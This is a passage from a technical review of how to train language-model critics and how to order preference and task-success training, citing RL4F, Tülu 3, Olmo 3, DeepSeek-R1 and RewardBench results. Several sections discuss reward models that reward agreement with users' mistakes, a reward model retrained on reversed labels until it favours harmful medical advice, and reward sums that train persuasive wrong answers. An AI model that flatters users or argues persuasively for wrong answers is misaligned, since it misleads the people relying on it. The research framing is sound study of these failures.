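The most relevant of these studies for critics is *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, in which Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025) had 126 people solve math and trivia questions using step-by-step plans written by language models. Like a critique, a plan helps only through what its reader does with it. The plans were not allowed to reveal the answer.

The study used 300 questions with two plans each. For each question, a user first chose the plan that looked more helpful, then received one of the two at random. The user followed it one step at a time, with a calculator or web search, for up to three minutes. The researchers collected 5,584 comparisons and 4,388 attempts.

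Because a skilled user may succeed even with a poor plan, they estimated skill and difficulty together using a model from educational testing:

P(correct on the first try) = σ( γ · (θ − β) )

Here θ is the user's skill, β is the difficulty of the question with a particular plan, and γ sets how sharply success depends on the gap between θ and β. A similar equation models the time taken by users who succeed. Both plans are for the same question, so the one with the lower β is more helpful.

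People did better with plans than without them, but they were poor at predicting which plan would help more. Users' choices, the scores of six reward models and GPT-4o's judgments all identified the more helpful plan less than 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Testing the plans on a GPT-4o agent with the same kinds of tools was no better at identifying it. Users were about equally successful with plans they had personally preferred and plans they had rejected, so individual taste doesn't explain the poor predictions. Short plans and plans that repeated words from the question were more popular, but neither feature predicted success.

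The measure of helpfulness is noisy because each plan had only about seven attempts, and this makes the predictions look worse than they are. If 70% of users could succeed with one plan and 50% with the other, and seven users tried each, the better plan would have more successes only about 70% of the time. The times and the adjustment for skill add information, but even a perfect judge of plans would probably have scored well below 100%.

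Balepur and colleagues also read 100 failed attempts by users and models to use unhelpful plans. Often the steps were valid, but the user or model carried them out badly. A rater judging only correctness would approve such a plan, and it would pass a check of each step, because its weakness appears only when someone tries to use it.

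## Starting a critic from a preference-tuned checkpoint

Developers who want to train a critic often already have a chat model tuned on human preferences. They could train that model further with a reward for task success, or go back to its SFT checkpoint and train that instead. Akyürek and colleagues write that their method, RL4F, is "orthogonal to RLHF", meaning that a developer can use either method with or without the other. They used a checkpoint fine-tuned with RLHF in their experiments, but this doesn't show that the preference-tuned model is the better starting point.

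### The checkpoint in RL4F

RL4F's critic started from T5-large, a model pretrained on web text, not from an RLHF checkpoint. The task model in the main experiments was code-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3. According to the entries in Microsoft's *Is text-davinci-003 GPT 3.0 and different from ChatGPT, GPT-3.5?*, OpenAI listed it as a base model, which means it had pretraining but no preference tuning. If OpenAI's description is right, RL4F's main results involve no RLHF checkpoint.

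An appendix to the RL4F paper also reports a test with text-davinci-002, which OpenAI built on code-davinci-002 and listed as an InstructGPT model. OpenAI trained it with SFT on human-written examples and on outputs that labellers had given the top rating, so the training used human judgments but neither RLHF nor DPO. It is easy to mistake text-davinci-002 for an RLHF model, because OpenAI used the name InstructGPT both for the models in its RLHF paper and for models trained with this simpler method. OpenAI used PPO against a reward model for the next version, text-davinci-003.

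Despite the mistake, the claim that the methods are compatible is still correct. RLHF on a task model and RL4F on a critic change different sets of weights, so a developer can do both. RL4F lacks an example of this combination, but CTRL, a later method that rewards a critic when the revised program passes its tests, provides one. CTRL's critiques raised the pass rate of GPT-4o, which OpenAI had tuned partly on preferences, on one of the two benchmarks where Xie and colleagues tested the combination.

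If a critic starts from a preference-tuned checkpoint, both kinds of training act on the same weights, and the preference tuning could help or hinder the critic training. To find out which, a developer would have to train two critics that differ only in their starting checkpoint. An experiment in which only the task model is preference-tuned can't answer this question, even if it shows that the two kinds of training are compatible.

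### How the start affects the finish

The starting checkpoint is π₀ in the KL-penalised objective, so it affects both which responses the critic samples during training and how far training can move it. Suppose a task model has given a wrong answer, and the critic can approve it or object. Approval gets a reward of 0, because the task model keeps the wrong answer. An objection gets an average reward of 0.3, because the task model then repairs the answer 30% of the time. Suppose the SFT checkpoint objects to 30% of such answers, but preference tuning has made the other checkpoint more agreeable, so it objects to only 5%.

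| | SFT checkpoint | Agreeable preference-tuned checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Objects before training | 30% | 5% |
| Groups of eight critiques with at least one repair | 53% | 11% |
| Objects under the best policy, β = 0.1 | 90% | 51% |
| Objects under the best policy, β = 0.01 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

GRPO gets no training signal from the rewards when every critique in a group earns the same one. At the start of training, this would happen in about nine in ten groups for the agreeable checkpoint and about half for the SFT checkpoint. Both could eventually reach the same policy if the KL penalty is weak, but the agreeable checkpoint would take longer. With a stronger penalty, the agreeable checkpoint would still approve about half of the wrong answers after training.

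These rates are invented, and preference tuning could also make a checkpoint more likely to object, which would reverse the result. But the example shows that the answer may depend on the training settings. In RL4F, the KL coefficient started at 0.01 for planning and summarisation and far lower for sorting, so the KL penalty alone would have preserved little of the critic's starting behaviour.

### Instruction following and clear prose

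A critic has to follow requests such as "name one error and don't rewrite the answer", but a base model may continue the text instead. The appendix to the RL4F paper roughly tests how much instruction tuning helps. When code-davinci-002 critiqued and revised its own sorted lists, 21.6% of the results were correct, compared with 58.6% when the instruction-tuned text-davinci-002 did both jobs. About 64% of the lists had been correct before revision, so self-critique did harm in both cases, but much less with text-davinci-002. Part of the difference between the models may come from the revisions rather than the critiques, because text-davinci-002 wrote both.

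That improvement came from a model that had learned to follow instructions through SFT, so it doesn't show what preference tuning would add. In The Decoder's *GPT-3.5*, OpenAI researcher Jan Leike describes text-davinci-003 as scoring higher on preference ratings "without being fundamentally more capable" than the underlying model. If the same held for critics, preference tuning might make a critic's comments easier to read without making the critic better at finding mistakes. Clearer comments could still raise task success if the task model had trouble acting on unclear ones.

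### Reward models from successive Tülu 3 checkpoints

The Tülu 3 team released the weights from each stage of its post-training, so other researchers can compare the stages as starting points. In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model from each checkpoint on the same small preference dataset, searching for a suitable learning rate for each. They tested the reward models on RewardBench, which has 2,985 pairs of a better and a worse answer. The table gives the percentage of pairs that each reward model ranked correctly.

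| Starting checkpoint | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 93.9 | 53.7 | 64.7 | 79.1 | 72.9 |
| Tülu 3 after SFT | 95.3 | 70.8 | 84.9 | 85.8 | 84.2 |
| Tülu 3 after DPO | 94.7 | 69.1 | 82.3 | 80.1 | 81.6 |
| Tülu 3 final, after RLVR | 93.3 | 65.6 | 83.5 | 78.5 | 80.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 95.3 | 68.2 | 84.6 | 84.7 | 83.2 |
| Hermes 3 (SFT and DPO) | 95.5 | 71.3 | 83.8 | 74.0 | 81.1 |

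SFT produced the largest change, a gain of 11.3 points over the base model. DPO then lowered the average by 2.6 points. The last drop, from 81.6 to 80.2, came from reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards, so we shouldn't attribute it to preference tuning.

The reasoning column is the most relevant to a critic that has to find mistakes. About 69% of its pairs test whether code is correct, and the rest are about math. DPO lowered the reasoning score by 5.7 points, most of what SFT had added. After the final stage, the score was slightly below the base model's. Ahrabian and colleagues find this last drop surprising because the final stage was meant to improve math. They suggest that tuning a model towards human preferences may slightly degrade its other abilities, but they didn't test this explanation and say it needs further work.

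The other two models in the table make a general rule less likely. Meta also used DPO on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the reward model built on it scored 84.7 on reasoning, close to the Tülu 3 SFT result. The one built on Hermes 3 scored only 74.0. All three recipes start from the same base model and include DPO, so how much DPO lowers the score seems to depend on the rest of the recipe. We can't measure this effect for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct or Hermes 3, because the comparison has no SFT-only version of either.

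Ahrabian and colleagues compared training stages in only one lineage, used one small dataset, and reported one selected run for each checkpoint. The 5.7-point gap in reasoning, measured on nearly 3,000 pairs, is probably too large to be explained by the choice of questions, but it could partly reflect random variation between training runs. The model family can also matter more than the training stage. Among 40 chat models, replacing a Llama 3 model with the best model of similar size improved reward models by 3% to 14%, while training Tülu 3 beyond SFT lowered reward model performance by 3% to 5%.

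A larger limitation is that these results come from reward models, which don't write. A reward model reads an answer and outputs a number through a new final layer, while a critic generates sentences through the output layer that preference tuning has shaped. Results from a reward model would therefore show whether the checkpoint had lost knowledge about code, but not whether it had learned to explain bugs more clearly.

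### RewardBench 2 finds almost no difference

In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) repeated much of this comparison with far more training data. Their benchmark has 1,865 prompts, most with one correct answer and three incorrect ones, so guessing scores about 25%. They trained 120 reward models, varying the starting checkpoint, data, learning rate and number of passes over the data. The table gives the best average score for each Tülu 3 checkpoint.

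| Preference data | Comparisons | From SFT | From DPO | From the final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 80,000 | 66.7 | 66.0 | 65.2 |
| Tülu | 270,000 | 63.5 | 62.0 | 62.5 |
| Both | 350,000 | 68.2 | 68.7 | 68.7 |

The SFT checkpoint was slightly ahead with either dataset alone and slightly behind with both. These gaps are too small to mean much, because each average has a standard error of roughly 1.3 points from the choice of questions. Malik and colleagues also ran most of their early trials on the SFT checkpoint and reported the best run for each combination, so it had more chances to score well by luck.

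Another complication is that the Tülu 3 team had already used the Tülu comparisons for DPO, so the DPO checkpoint had less to learn than the SFT checkpoint when Malik and colleagues trained on them. This could explain why the DPO checkpoint trailed by 1.5 points with that training data, but the gap could also be due to chance.

The math results are in the opposite direction from those of Ahrabian and colleagues. With both datasets, the reward model built on the DPO checkpoint scored 62.8% on math, compared with 57.9% for the one built on the SFT checkpoint. That is a difference of nine questions out of 183, which is weak evidence that starting from the DPO checkpoint helps, but it doesn't fit a general loss of reasoning after DPO.

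The amount of training data may partly explain why the two studies disagree. The SFT checkpoint led the DPO checkpoint by 2.6 points in the experiment with a small dataset and trailed it by 0.5 in the one with 350,000 comparisons. We would expect this pattern if enough later training overwrites the effects of the starting checkpoint. But the experiments used different benchmarks, and the SFT checkpoint's lead was larger with 270,000 comparisons than with 80,000.

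The studies agree that some post-training beats none. With both datasets, Malik and colleagues' reward model scored 64.9 when it started from the Llama base checkpoint, below all three Tülu 3 versions and well below the 72.8 from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For Alibaba's Qwen2.5, the base checkpoint gave 68.2 and the instruction-tuned one 73.3. Malik and colleagues conclude that abilities from post-training carry over to the reward model. A developer therefore has good reason not to start a critic from the base model, but much weaker reason to choose SFT over DPO or the reverse.

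### Flattery, variety and calibration

Even if a preference-tuned checkpoint has as much knowledge as its SFT predecessor, it might behave in ways that are bad for a critic. One is telling people what they want to hear, which would lead a critic to approve wrong answers. Shapira and colleagues found that reward models sometimes favour agreement with a user's mistake, so policies trained against them could well become more agreeable.

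In a control experiment in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) trained a strong reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, on 1,000 pairs of medical answers. Both answers in each pair gave sound advice, and the label favoured the politer one. Before this training, the model never scored harmful advice above sound advice in 799 test pairs. Afterwards, it did so in 9.5% of all the pairs and 22% of the medical pairs.

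The researchers noticed that the politer answers in training were also less specific, and that the harmful answers in the test were the more reassuring ones. A reward model that learned to reward reassurance would make these errors. But the effect was narrow, since the same model scored the harmful answer higher in only 0.1% of pairs on a separate set of open-ended questions. Training a critic for task success also discourages flattery, because approving a wrong answer earns no reward, as long as the critic objects often enough to learn what does earn reward.

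Preference tuning might also make a checkpoint's critiques less varied, and reinforcement learning needs critiques that lead to different results. Malik and colleagues ran into a related problem when they tested reward models by having them choose among 16 answers. They considered using the final Tülu 3 model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to write the answers, but these models got so many right that it made little difference which answer a reward model chose. They instead used the Tülu 3 SFT checkpoint, whose answers varied more in quality.

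The stronger models' results varied less because more of their answers were correct, so this isn't evidence that preference tuning made the text itself repetitive. Similarly, if nearly all of a critic's critiques led to a repair, GRPO would have little left to learn from them. A critic that gives nearly the same unhelpful comment every time is more worrying, but a developer who measures only the spread of rewards within a group couldn't tell it from the successful one.

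Calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right, matters because a critic has to decide when a suspected error is worth raising. A constant bias is fairly easy to correct with training. Suppose the critic estimates a 20% chance of error whenever the true chance is 40%. Reinforcement learning can teach it to object when its estimate reaches 20%, and the final answers will be as good as if it had been calibrated. But if preference tuning makes the critic equally confident about answers with a 10% and a 40% chance of being wrong, no change of threshold can separate them, and the critic would have to relearn the distinction.

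RewardBench 2 includes a partial test of this. Its "Ties" section contains questions with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A reward model does well if it scores every correct answer above every incorrect one and doesn't separate the correct answers too widely. Starting the reward model from the DPO checkpoint instead of the SFT checkpoint lowered the result by 7 points with the Tülu data and by 1.5 with the Skywork data, but raised it by 3.4 with both. The section has only 102 questions, and these results don't show a consistent harm or benefit. The test also uses gaps between scores rather than stated probabilities, so a critic's calibration could behave differently.

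### Starting from the same family as the task model

Malik and colleagues found a much larger effect when they used the reward models to train a policy. They ran PPO on the Tülu 3 SFT checkpoint with 17 reward models and scored each policy on nine tasks. The SFT checkpoint averaged 54.1 before PPO. In the table, "best of 16" is the average score on a different set of tasks when the reward model only chooses among finished answers.

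| Reward model's start and data | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 SFT, both datasets | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tülu 3 final, both datasets | 68.7 | 52.4 | 59.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, both datasets | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Tülu 3 SFT, Skywork data only | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Tülu 3 SFT, Tülu data, three passes | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |

The reward model from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was the best of these at ranking and choosing answers, yet PPO with it barely improved the policy. PPO with a reward model that scored far lower on the benchmark, 49.8, led to a gain of 6 points because that reward model came from the same lineage as the policy and was trained on comparisons from the same set of prompts. Malik and colleagues repeated the Llama runs with a weaker KL penalty, and the gap remained.

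The two Tülu 3 starts did almost equally well, although one had gone through DPO and RLVR and the other hadn't. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has the same base model as Tülu 3, so sharing a base model wasn't enough. Shared post-training seems to be what mattered, whether or not it included preference tuning. Malik and colleagues identify the pattern but don't establish its cause.

This may not apply to critics. CTRL's reward comes from unit tests, so a mismatch between two learned models can't distort it in the same way. A critic that only advises a fixed task model also resembles the "best of 16" setting, where using a model from another lineage did no harm. The risk would be greater if a developer used the critic's feedback to train the task model, as Kim and colleagues did. But their critics all came from one checkpoint, so their results can't show whether lineage matters.

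A critic may also be too lenient when it and the task model come from the same model. Malik and colleagues compared how reward models ranked eight language models' answers to 977 prompts. Reward models ranked answers from their own starting model, or its close relatives, slightly higher than other reward models did. This bias was statistically significant and remained when the researchers separated the reward models by training data. If critics have the same bias, one that starts from the task model's checkpoint would miss more of that model's faults. A reward for task success should reduce the problem, because the critic would lose reward for missing those faults.

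### How easily later training overwrites a preference

Puri and Prakash's main experiment shows how quickly further training can change what a model favours. They trained the Llama-based Skywork reward model and a similar one based on Qwen3-8B, each on 1,000 pairs from a single domain, medical or financial advice, with the harmful answer marked as better. They also trained the two underlying instruction-tuned language models on the same data, by SFT on the harmful answers and by DPO on the pairs. The table gives the percentage of the 799 test pairs, from eight domains, in which each model favoured the harmful answer.

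| Model | Before | After medical pairs | After financial pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama language model, SFT | 24.8 | 54.2 | 56.1 |
| Llama language model, DPO | 24.8 | 66.8 | 71.2 |
| Llama reward model | 0 | 87.6 | 95.5 or 97.6 |
| Qwen language model, SFT | 22.5 | 46.3 | 47.4 |
| Qwen language model, DPO | 22.5 | 30.0 | 30.9 |
| Qwen reward model | 0 | 91.5 | 95.7 |

Puri and Prakash report both 95.5% and 97.6% for the Llama reward model after financial training, but the difference doesn't affect the conclusion. They describe reward models as more vulnerable than language models, but the two were measured differently. A reward model's preference is the answer it scores higher, while a language model's is the text to which it assigns a higher probability per token. After DPO, the Llama model assigned the harmful text a higher probability in about two thirds of pairs, but none of 800 answers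 that the DPO models wrote to open-ended questions counted as misaligned.

The experiment also doesn't compare starting checkpoints. The reward models had already been trained on 26 million comparisons, while the language models started as instruction-tuned models. So the results aren't evidence for starting a critic from an SFT checkpoint rather than a preference-tuned one.

These results bear on how long an inherited preference lasts. Both reward models initially favoured the sound answer in every pair on this test. After ten training steps, they still favoured it in more than 90% of pairs, but after 63 steps the preference had reversed. Their other abilities declined less. The Llama reward model lost only about 5 points on RewardBench 2 and still outscored the unmodified Qwen reward model.

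If critics behave similarly, a developer can't count on a checkpoint keeping its tact or caution when it is trained on a reward for something else. It would be more likely to keep its knowledge of programming, particularly since it needs that knowledge to earn a task-success reward. This is an extrapolation from reward models trained on deliberately reversed labels, and training a critic on unit tests is unlikely to oppose its starting preferences as directly as those labels did.

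### The value network's start is a separate matter

Advice about initialising "the critic" may refer to PPO's value network rather than a model that writes critiques. Akyürek and colleagues used PPO to train RL4F's T5 critic in 2023, which also required a value network. A poorly initialised value network can distort early training. If critiques earn an average reward of 0.4 but the value network predicts 0, a critique that earns 0.3 gets an advantage of +0.3 instead of −0.1, so PPO makes it more likely even though it is below average.

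Initializing the value network with a reward model's weights, as in Tülu 3, makes most sense when the policy trains against that same reward model. If unit tests supply the reward, a preference score is on a different scale and may track something other than whether the tests pass. In either case, the value network only guides training and isn't part of the finished critic. GRPO doesn't need this initialization because it has no value network.

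### What existing critics started from

Unlike RL4F's critic, CTRL's started from an instruction-tuned checkpoint, Qwen2.5-Coder-Instruct. A model with "Instruct" in its name may or may not be preference-tuned, since developers use the word both for models that have had only SFT and for models that have also had DPO or RLHF. Yu and colleagues' critic started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had tuned on human preferences. Its critiques led to more correct answers, so starting from a preference-tuned checkpoint can work, though the SFT checkpoint might have worked better.

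RL4F, CTRL and Critique-RL also use supervised fine-tuning to train the starting checkpoint on critiques before reinforcement learning. This could remove some of the differences between checkpoints, such as how readily each one objects. In CTRL, the fine-tuning alone improved the critic's verdicts. Without this stage, the choice of starting checkpoint would probably matter more.

The public Tülu 3 checkpoints could be used to test this directly. A developer could train one critic from the SFT checkpoint and another from the DPO checkpoint, with the same example critiques, task model and task-success reward, and repeat each run several times. Counting the wrong answers fixed separately from the correct answers spoiled would show whether a difference came from better advice or from a different tendency to object. Repeating the comparison with a weaker KL penalty would show whether the gap is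 permanent or one critic just starts more slowly. If the final pass rates were 10% and 12%, the test would need about 2,000 problems per critic for the gap to reach two standard errors, though comparing the critics problem by problem could reduce that number.

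## Training for preference and for task success in one pipeline

A critic that starts from a preference-tuned checkpoint is trained first for preference and then for task success. Many models that write answers are trained in the same order, and several developers have published scores measured after each stage. Developers can also reverse the order or reward both preference and task success in the same run.

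### What the order changes in theory

On paper, the order makes no difference. Suppose the preference stage uses a coefficient β₁, the success stage uses β₂, and the second stage's KL penalty applies to movement away from the first stage's final checkpoint. Applying the exact solution to the KL-penalised objective twice gives

p(y) ∝ p₀(y) · exp( r(y)/β₁ + s(y)/β₂ )

where r is the preference score and s is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Swapping the stages only swaps the two terms. A single stage with the reward r + (β₁/β₂)·s and the coefficient β₁ has the same solution.

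The four-answer example, with its clear, terse, persuasive and careless answers, started with a success rate of 60% and a mean preference score of 0.40. With β₁ = 1 and β₂ = 0.5, the three options give these results:

| Training | Success after stage one | Preference after stage one | Success at the end | Preference at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference, then success | 47% | 2.22 | 87% | 1.74 |
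| Success, then preference | 92% | 0.61 | 87% | 1.74 |
| Both at once | – | – | 87% | 1.74 |

However, overdoing the last stage does much more harm when preference comes last than when success does. If success comes last with almost no KL penalty, the wrong answers disappear and the clear answer makes up 79% of what remains. The mean preference score is then 1.57, which preserves much of the first stage's gain. If preference comes last with almost no penalty, nearly all the answers become the persuasive wrong one and success falls towards zero. This is a reason to put success last on prompts where a program can check the answer.

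The second stage penalises movement away from the checkpoint produced by the first stage. If it used the SFT checkpoint as the reference instead, its best policy would be the same as if the first stage had been skipped.

In practice, training differs from the formula in ways that can make the order of the stages matter. The policy learns only from answers it samples, so the first stage determines which answers are available for the second to learn from. The stages usually use different prompts, but they change the same weights, so training on math problems can alter how a model gives advice. Some developers also leave out the KL penalty or repeatedly change its reference checkpoint.

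### Preference first: Tülu 3 and Olmo 3

*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) reports scores for its largest model, which has 405 billion parameters, after SFT, DPO and RLVR. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports scores after the same stages for a later family of models, also from the Allen Institute for AI. The "Think" models in that family write out their reasoning before they answer.

In the table, AlpacaEval 2 measures preference. A language model compares each answer with a reference model's answer, and the score is the win percentage, corrected for length. The other tests measure correctness. AIME is a math competition, and IFEval tests instruction following.

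| Model and test | SFT | DPO | RLVR | Longer RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 405B, AlpacaEval 2 | 30.4 | 49.8 | 51.4 | – |
| Tülu 3 405B, MATH | 63.4 | 59.9 | 67.3 | – |
| Tülu 3 405B, HumanEval | 95.7 | 97.2 | 95.9 | – |
| Olmo 3 Think 7B, AlpacaEval 2 | 43.9 | 50.6 | 52.1 | – |
| Olmo 3 Think 7B, MATH | 94.4 | 92.4 | 95.1 | – |
| Olmo 3 Think 7B, LiveCodeBench | 67.8 | 75.1 | 75.2 | – |
| Olmo 3 Think 32B, AlpacaEval 2 | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |
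| Olmo 3 Think 32B, AIME 2025 | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| Olmo 3 Think 32B, LiveCodeBench | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 |
| Olmo 3 Think 32B, IFEval | 83.9 | 80.6 | 89.0 | 93.8 |

DPO raised the preference score of all three models, by 7 to 19 points. Its effect on correctness was mixed. It lowered the MATH scores of Tülu 3 and the smaller Olmo model, and the IFEval score of the larger Olmo model, but it raised the LiveCodeBench scores of both Olmo models by at least 6 points. These programming gains are sizable, although the RLHF Book describes preference tuning as largely about style, with a smaller gain in capabilities.

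RLVR more than recovered each of those losses. It raised Tülu 3's MATH score from 59.9 to 67.3 and the larger Olmo model's IFEval score from 80.6 to 89.0. The RLVR prompts that Lambert and colleagues released cover math and instruction following but not programming, and Tülu 3's HumanEval score fell by 1.3 points. That is about two of the 164 problems, so the drop could be due to chance.

AlpacaEval scores rose slightly during RLVR for Tülu 3 and the smaller Olmo model, but RLVR eventually undid all of the larger Olmo model's preference gains. Its score fell from 78.6 to 74.2 after 750 training steps and to 69.1 after 2,300, the same score it had after SFT. Between steps 750 and 2,300, its AIME 2025 score rose by 5.6 points. The Olmo 3 team had continued the same run on the same data, so this is better evidence of a trade-off than a comparison between stages that differ in several ways. The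 team measured a standard deviation of about 1.2 points between repeated AlpacaEval tests, so the last drop of 5.1 points is about three times the noise expected in a difference between two scores, though it comes from a single run.

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), a study of the Olmo 3 checkpoints, describes the reinforcement learning stage as a variant of GRPO with verifiable rewards and no KL penalty, so nothing in the objective keeps the policy near the DPO checkpoint. A penalty might have preserved more of the preference gain, but perhaps only by slowing training overall. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty acted much like early stopping, and stopping this run at 750 steps would have left its AlpacaEval score 5 points higher and its AIME score nearly 6 points lower.

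The last stage can also undo gains in other kinds of correctness. On PopQA, a test of factual recall, the larger Olmo model scored 33.1 after SFT and 37.0 after DPO, then fell to 31.9 after training on problems with checkable answers and to 30.9 after more of that training. The longer training improved competition math, so a developer who tracks only the rewarded tasks would miss the decline in factual recall.

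### Reinforcement learning from the SFT and DPO checkpoints

The scores after each stage come from one sequence of training, so they can't show what RLVR would have achieved without DPO, or whether the reverse order would have worked better.

The Olmo 3 team ran reinforcement learning from both the SFT checkpoint and the DPO checkpoint, and found greater improvements when it followed DPO. This is the most direct evidence here that a preference stage can help later training for task success. Results from reward models built on the Tülu 3 checkpoints were less encouraging, with no consistent advantage for either starting point.

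One possible reason is that the DPO checkpoint already solved more problems, so GRPO had fewer groups in which every answer was wrong. Such groups give no training signal. With eight answers per group, the chance that a group contains at least one correct answer is 34% at a solve rate of 5% and 57% at a solve rate of 10%.

The DPO data may not have reflected human preferences much, though. *Olmo 3* describes it as "high-contrast paired data", and the study of its checkpoints mentions GPT-judged pairs only as an addition for the separate Instruct models. DPO on pairs with a large gap in quality could teach better reasoning as well as a more pleasing style, which would fit the gains on AIME and LiveCodeBench. The result therefore supports DPO on this kind of data more than it supports preference tuning in general.

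The comparison also doesn't include the reverse order, which would be expensive to test at full scale. According to the RLHF Book, reinforcement learning for the longer-trained 32B model took four weeks on 200 GPUs.

An earlier model family from the same institute followed a similar sequence. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that RLVR after DPO brought notable improvements at both model sizes it initially covered. Like the Tülu 3 scores, this result describes the effect of adding a stage and does not compare different orders.

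### Success first: DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek put most of its training for correctness before its training for preference. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives scores for three intermediate checkpoints and the finished model:

1. **Dev1** came from SFT on thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning.
2. **Dev2** added reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards for correct answers, plus a reward for keeping the reasoning in one language.
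3. **Dev3** came from a second round of SFT, on about 600,000 reasoning examples and 200,000 others.
4. **R1** added 1,700 steps of reinforcement learning. Preference rewards entered only in the last 400.

DeepSeek also trained a separate model, R1-Zero, with reinforcement learning on correctness directly after pretraining. ArenaHard, like AlpacaEval, uses a language model to compare answers. The Codeforces rating estimates how the model would rank among human competitors in programming contests.

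| Test | R1-Zero | Dev1 | Dev2 | Dev3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| ArenaHard | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| LiveCodeBench | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| Codeforces rating | 1444 | 1534 | 1687 | 1746 | 2029 |

R1-Zero was good at math, but its answers scored poorly with the judges. DeepSeek found them hard to read, and the reasoning sometimes mixed English and Chinese. Between Dev1 and Dev2, training mainly for correctness raised the AIME score by 15 points. It had little consistent effect on preference: AlpacaEval rose by 5.7 points and ArenaHard fell by 3.8.

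To make Dev3, DeepSeek went back to the pretrained model instead of continuing to train Dev2. It fine-tuned the pretrained model on reasoning data sampled from the reinforcement learning checkpoint, keeping only correct outputs and removing those that were hard to read because they mixed languages or had long paragraphs. Through these examples, Dev3 benefited from the earlier training for task success, and it scored higher than Dev2 on AIME.

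The final stage raised AlpacaEval by 25.5 points and ArenaHard by 16.7, and none of the correctness scores in the table fell. This doesn't show that preference training did no harm, because only the last 400 steps of the stage used a preference reward. The 1,300 steps before them may account for the large gain on Codeforces, and the last 400 may even have reduced it. Without scores from step 1,300, we can't separate the effects of the two parts.

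DeepSeek kept the preference phase short because, in a run with its helpfulness reward model, the reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces fell. Gao and colleagues found the same pattern using a gold reward model, where DeepSeek used a direct measure of correctness. DeepSeek's evidence is one training curve without a matched run, so it shows that the damage can happen in a real pipeline but not how often.

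Two other choices probably limited the damage. The last stage still included math, code and logic problems with rule-based rewards, so a policy that got worse at them would lose reward. The helpfulness reward model scored only the final summary of an answer, not the reasoning before it.

The KL penalty was a weaker safeguard. In the first reinforcement learning stage, DeepSeek set the penalty's coefficient to 0.001 and replaced the reference checkpoint with the latest policy every 400 steps. The second stage kept most of these settings. A penalty with a moving reference slows changes to the policy but sets no fixed limit on how far the policy can move from its starting point.

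The preference gains call for some caution too. DeepSeek trained the helpfulness reward model on judgments from DeepSeek-V3, an earlier DeepSeek model, which compared 66,000 pairs of answers. These comparisons used ArenaHard's prompt format, so part of the gain on that benchmark may come from learning what scores well under this form of judging. The judge also had to write its own answer first and look for mistakes, so the labels probably reflected correctness to some extent.

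People liked the final model, which shared first place in Chatbot Arena's style-adjusted ranking in January 2025. But the ranking covers only the final model, so it can't show how much the preference stage added to human approval.

### Adding the rewards, or requiring correctness first

The simplest way to reward preference and success in the same run is to add the two rewards. The table does this for the four answers, giving correctness a weight of 2. In the last column, an answer instead earns a reward for being pleasing only if it is correct.

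| Answer | Preference score r | Weighted sum, r + 2s | With the condition, s · (2 + r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and clear | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Correct and terse | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Wrong and persuasive | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Wrong and careless | −1 | −1 | 0 |

The weighted sum gives the persuasive wrong answer a higher score than the terse correct one. If GRPO samples four terse correct answers and four persuasive wrong ones for a difficult prompt, each wrong answer gets an advantage of +1 and each correct answer gets −1, so training makes the wrong answers more likely. Adding the condition reverses the signs, so training makes the correct answers more likely.

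The developer could also fix this group by raising the weight on correctness above 3, but this wouldn't help when every answer in a group is wrong. If four answers are persuasive and four careless, the persuasive ones get an advantage of +1 and the careless ones −1, whatever the weight on correctness. Because GRPO divides by the spread of rewards within the group, it reinforces persuasion here as strongly as it would reinforce correctness elsewhere. A weighted sum can therefore train a model to be most persuasive on the problems it can't solve. With the condition, all eight rewards are 0 and the policy learns nothing from the group.

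At β = 1, the best policy under the condition is correct 97% of the time, compared with 87% under the sum. Its mean preference score is lower, at 1.53 compared with 1.74, because persuasive wrong answers no longer raise the average.

The condition requires a check for every prompt, and mistakes in the check become mistakes in the reward. It also gives "I'm not sure" the same reward as a confident falsehood, although most people would rather have the admission. The preference score needs a lower limit, because otherwise a correct answer with a score of −3 would get a reward of −1 in the example, less than a wrong answer.

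DeepSeek tested adding a reward for one pleasing quality, language consistency, directly to a correctness reward. It measured consistency as the share of words in the reasoning that are in the target language. DeepSeek trained a 7-billion-parameter model with and without the consistency reward, starting from the same data. Without it, the model increasingly mixed languages in its reasoning. With it, the reasoning stayed consistent, math performance was about the same, and coding performance was slightly worse.

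This is a controlled comparison, unlike the scores after each stage of R1's training. It shows that adding a reward for even a harmless-looking preference to the reward for correctness can make a model slightly less correct. The model was small and language consistency is much narrower than overall preference, so the effect of a general preference reward on correctness could be quite different.

### Kimi K2 and a judge that learns from checked answers

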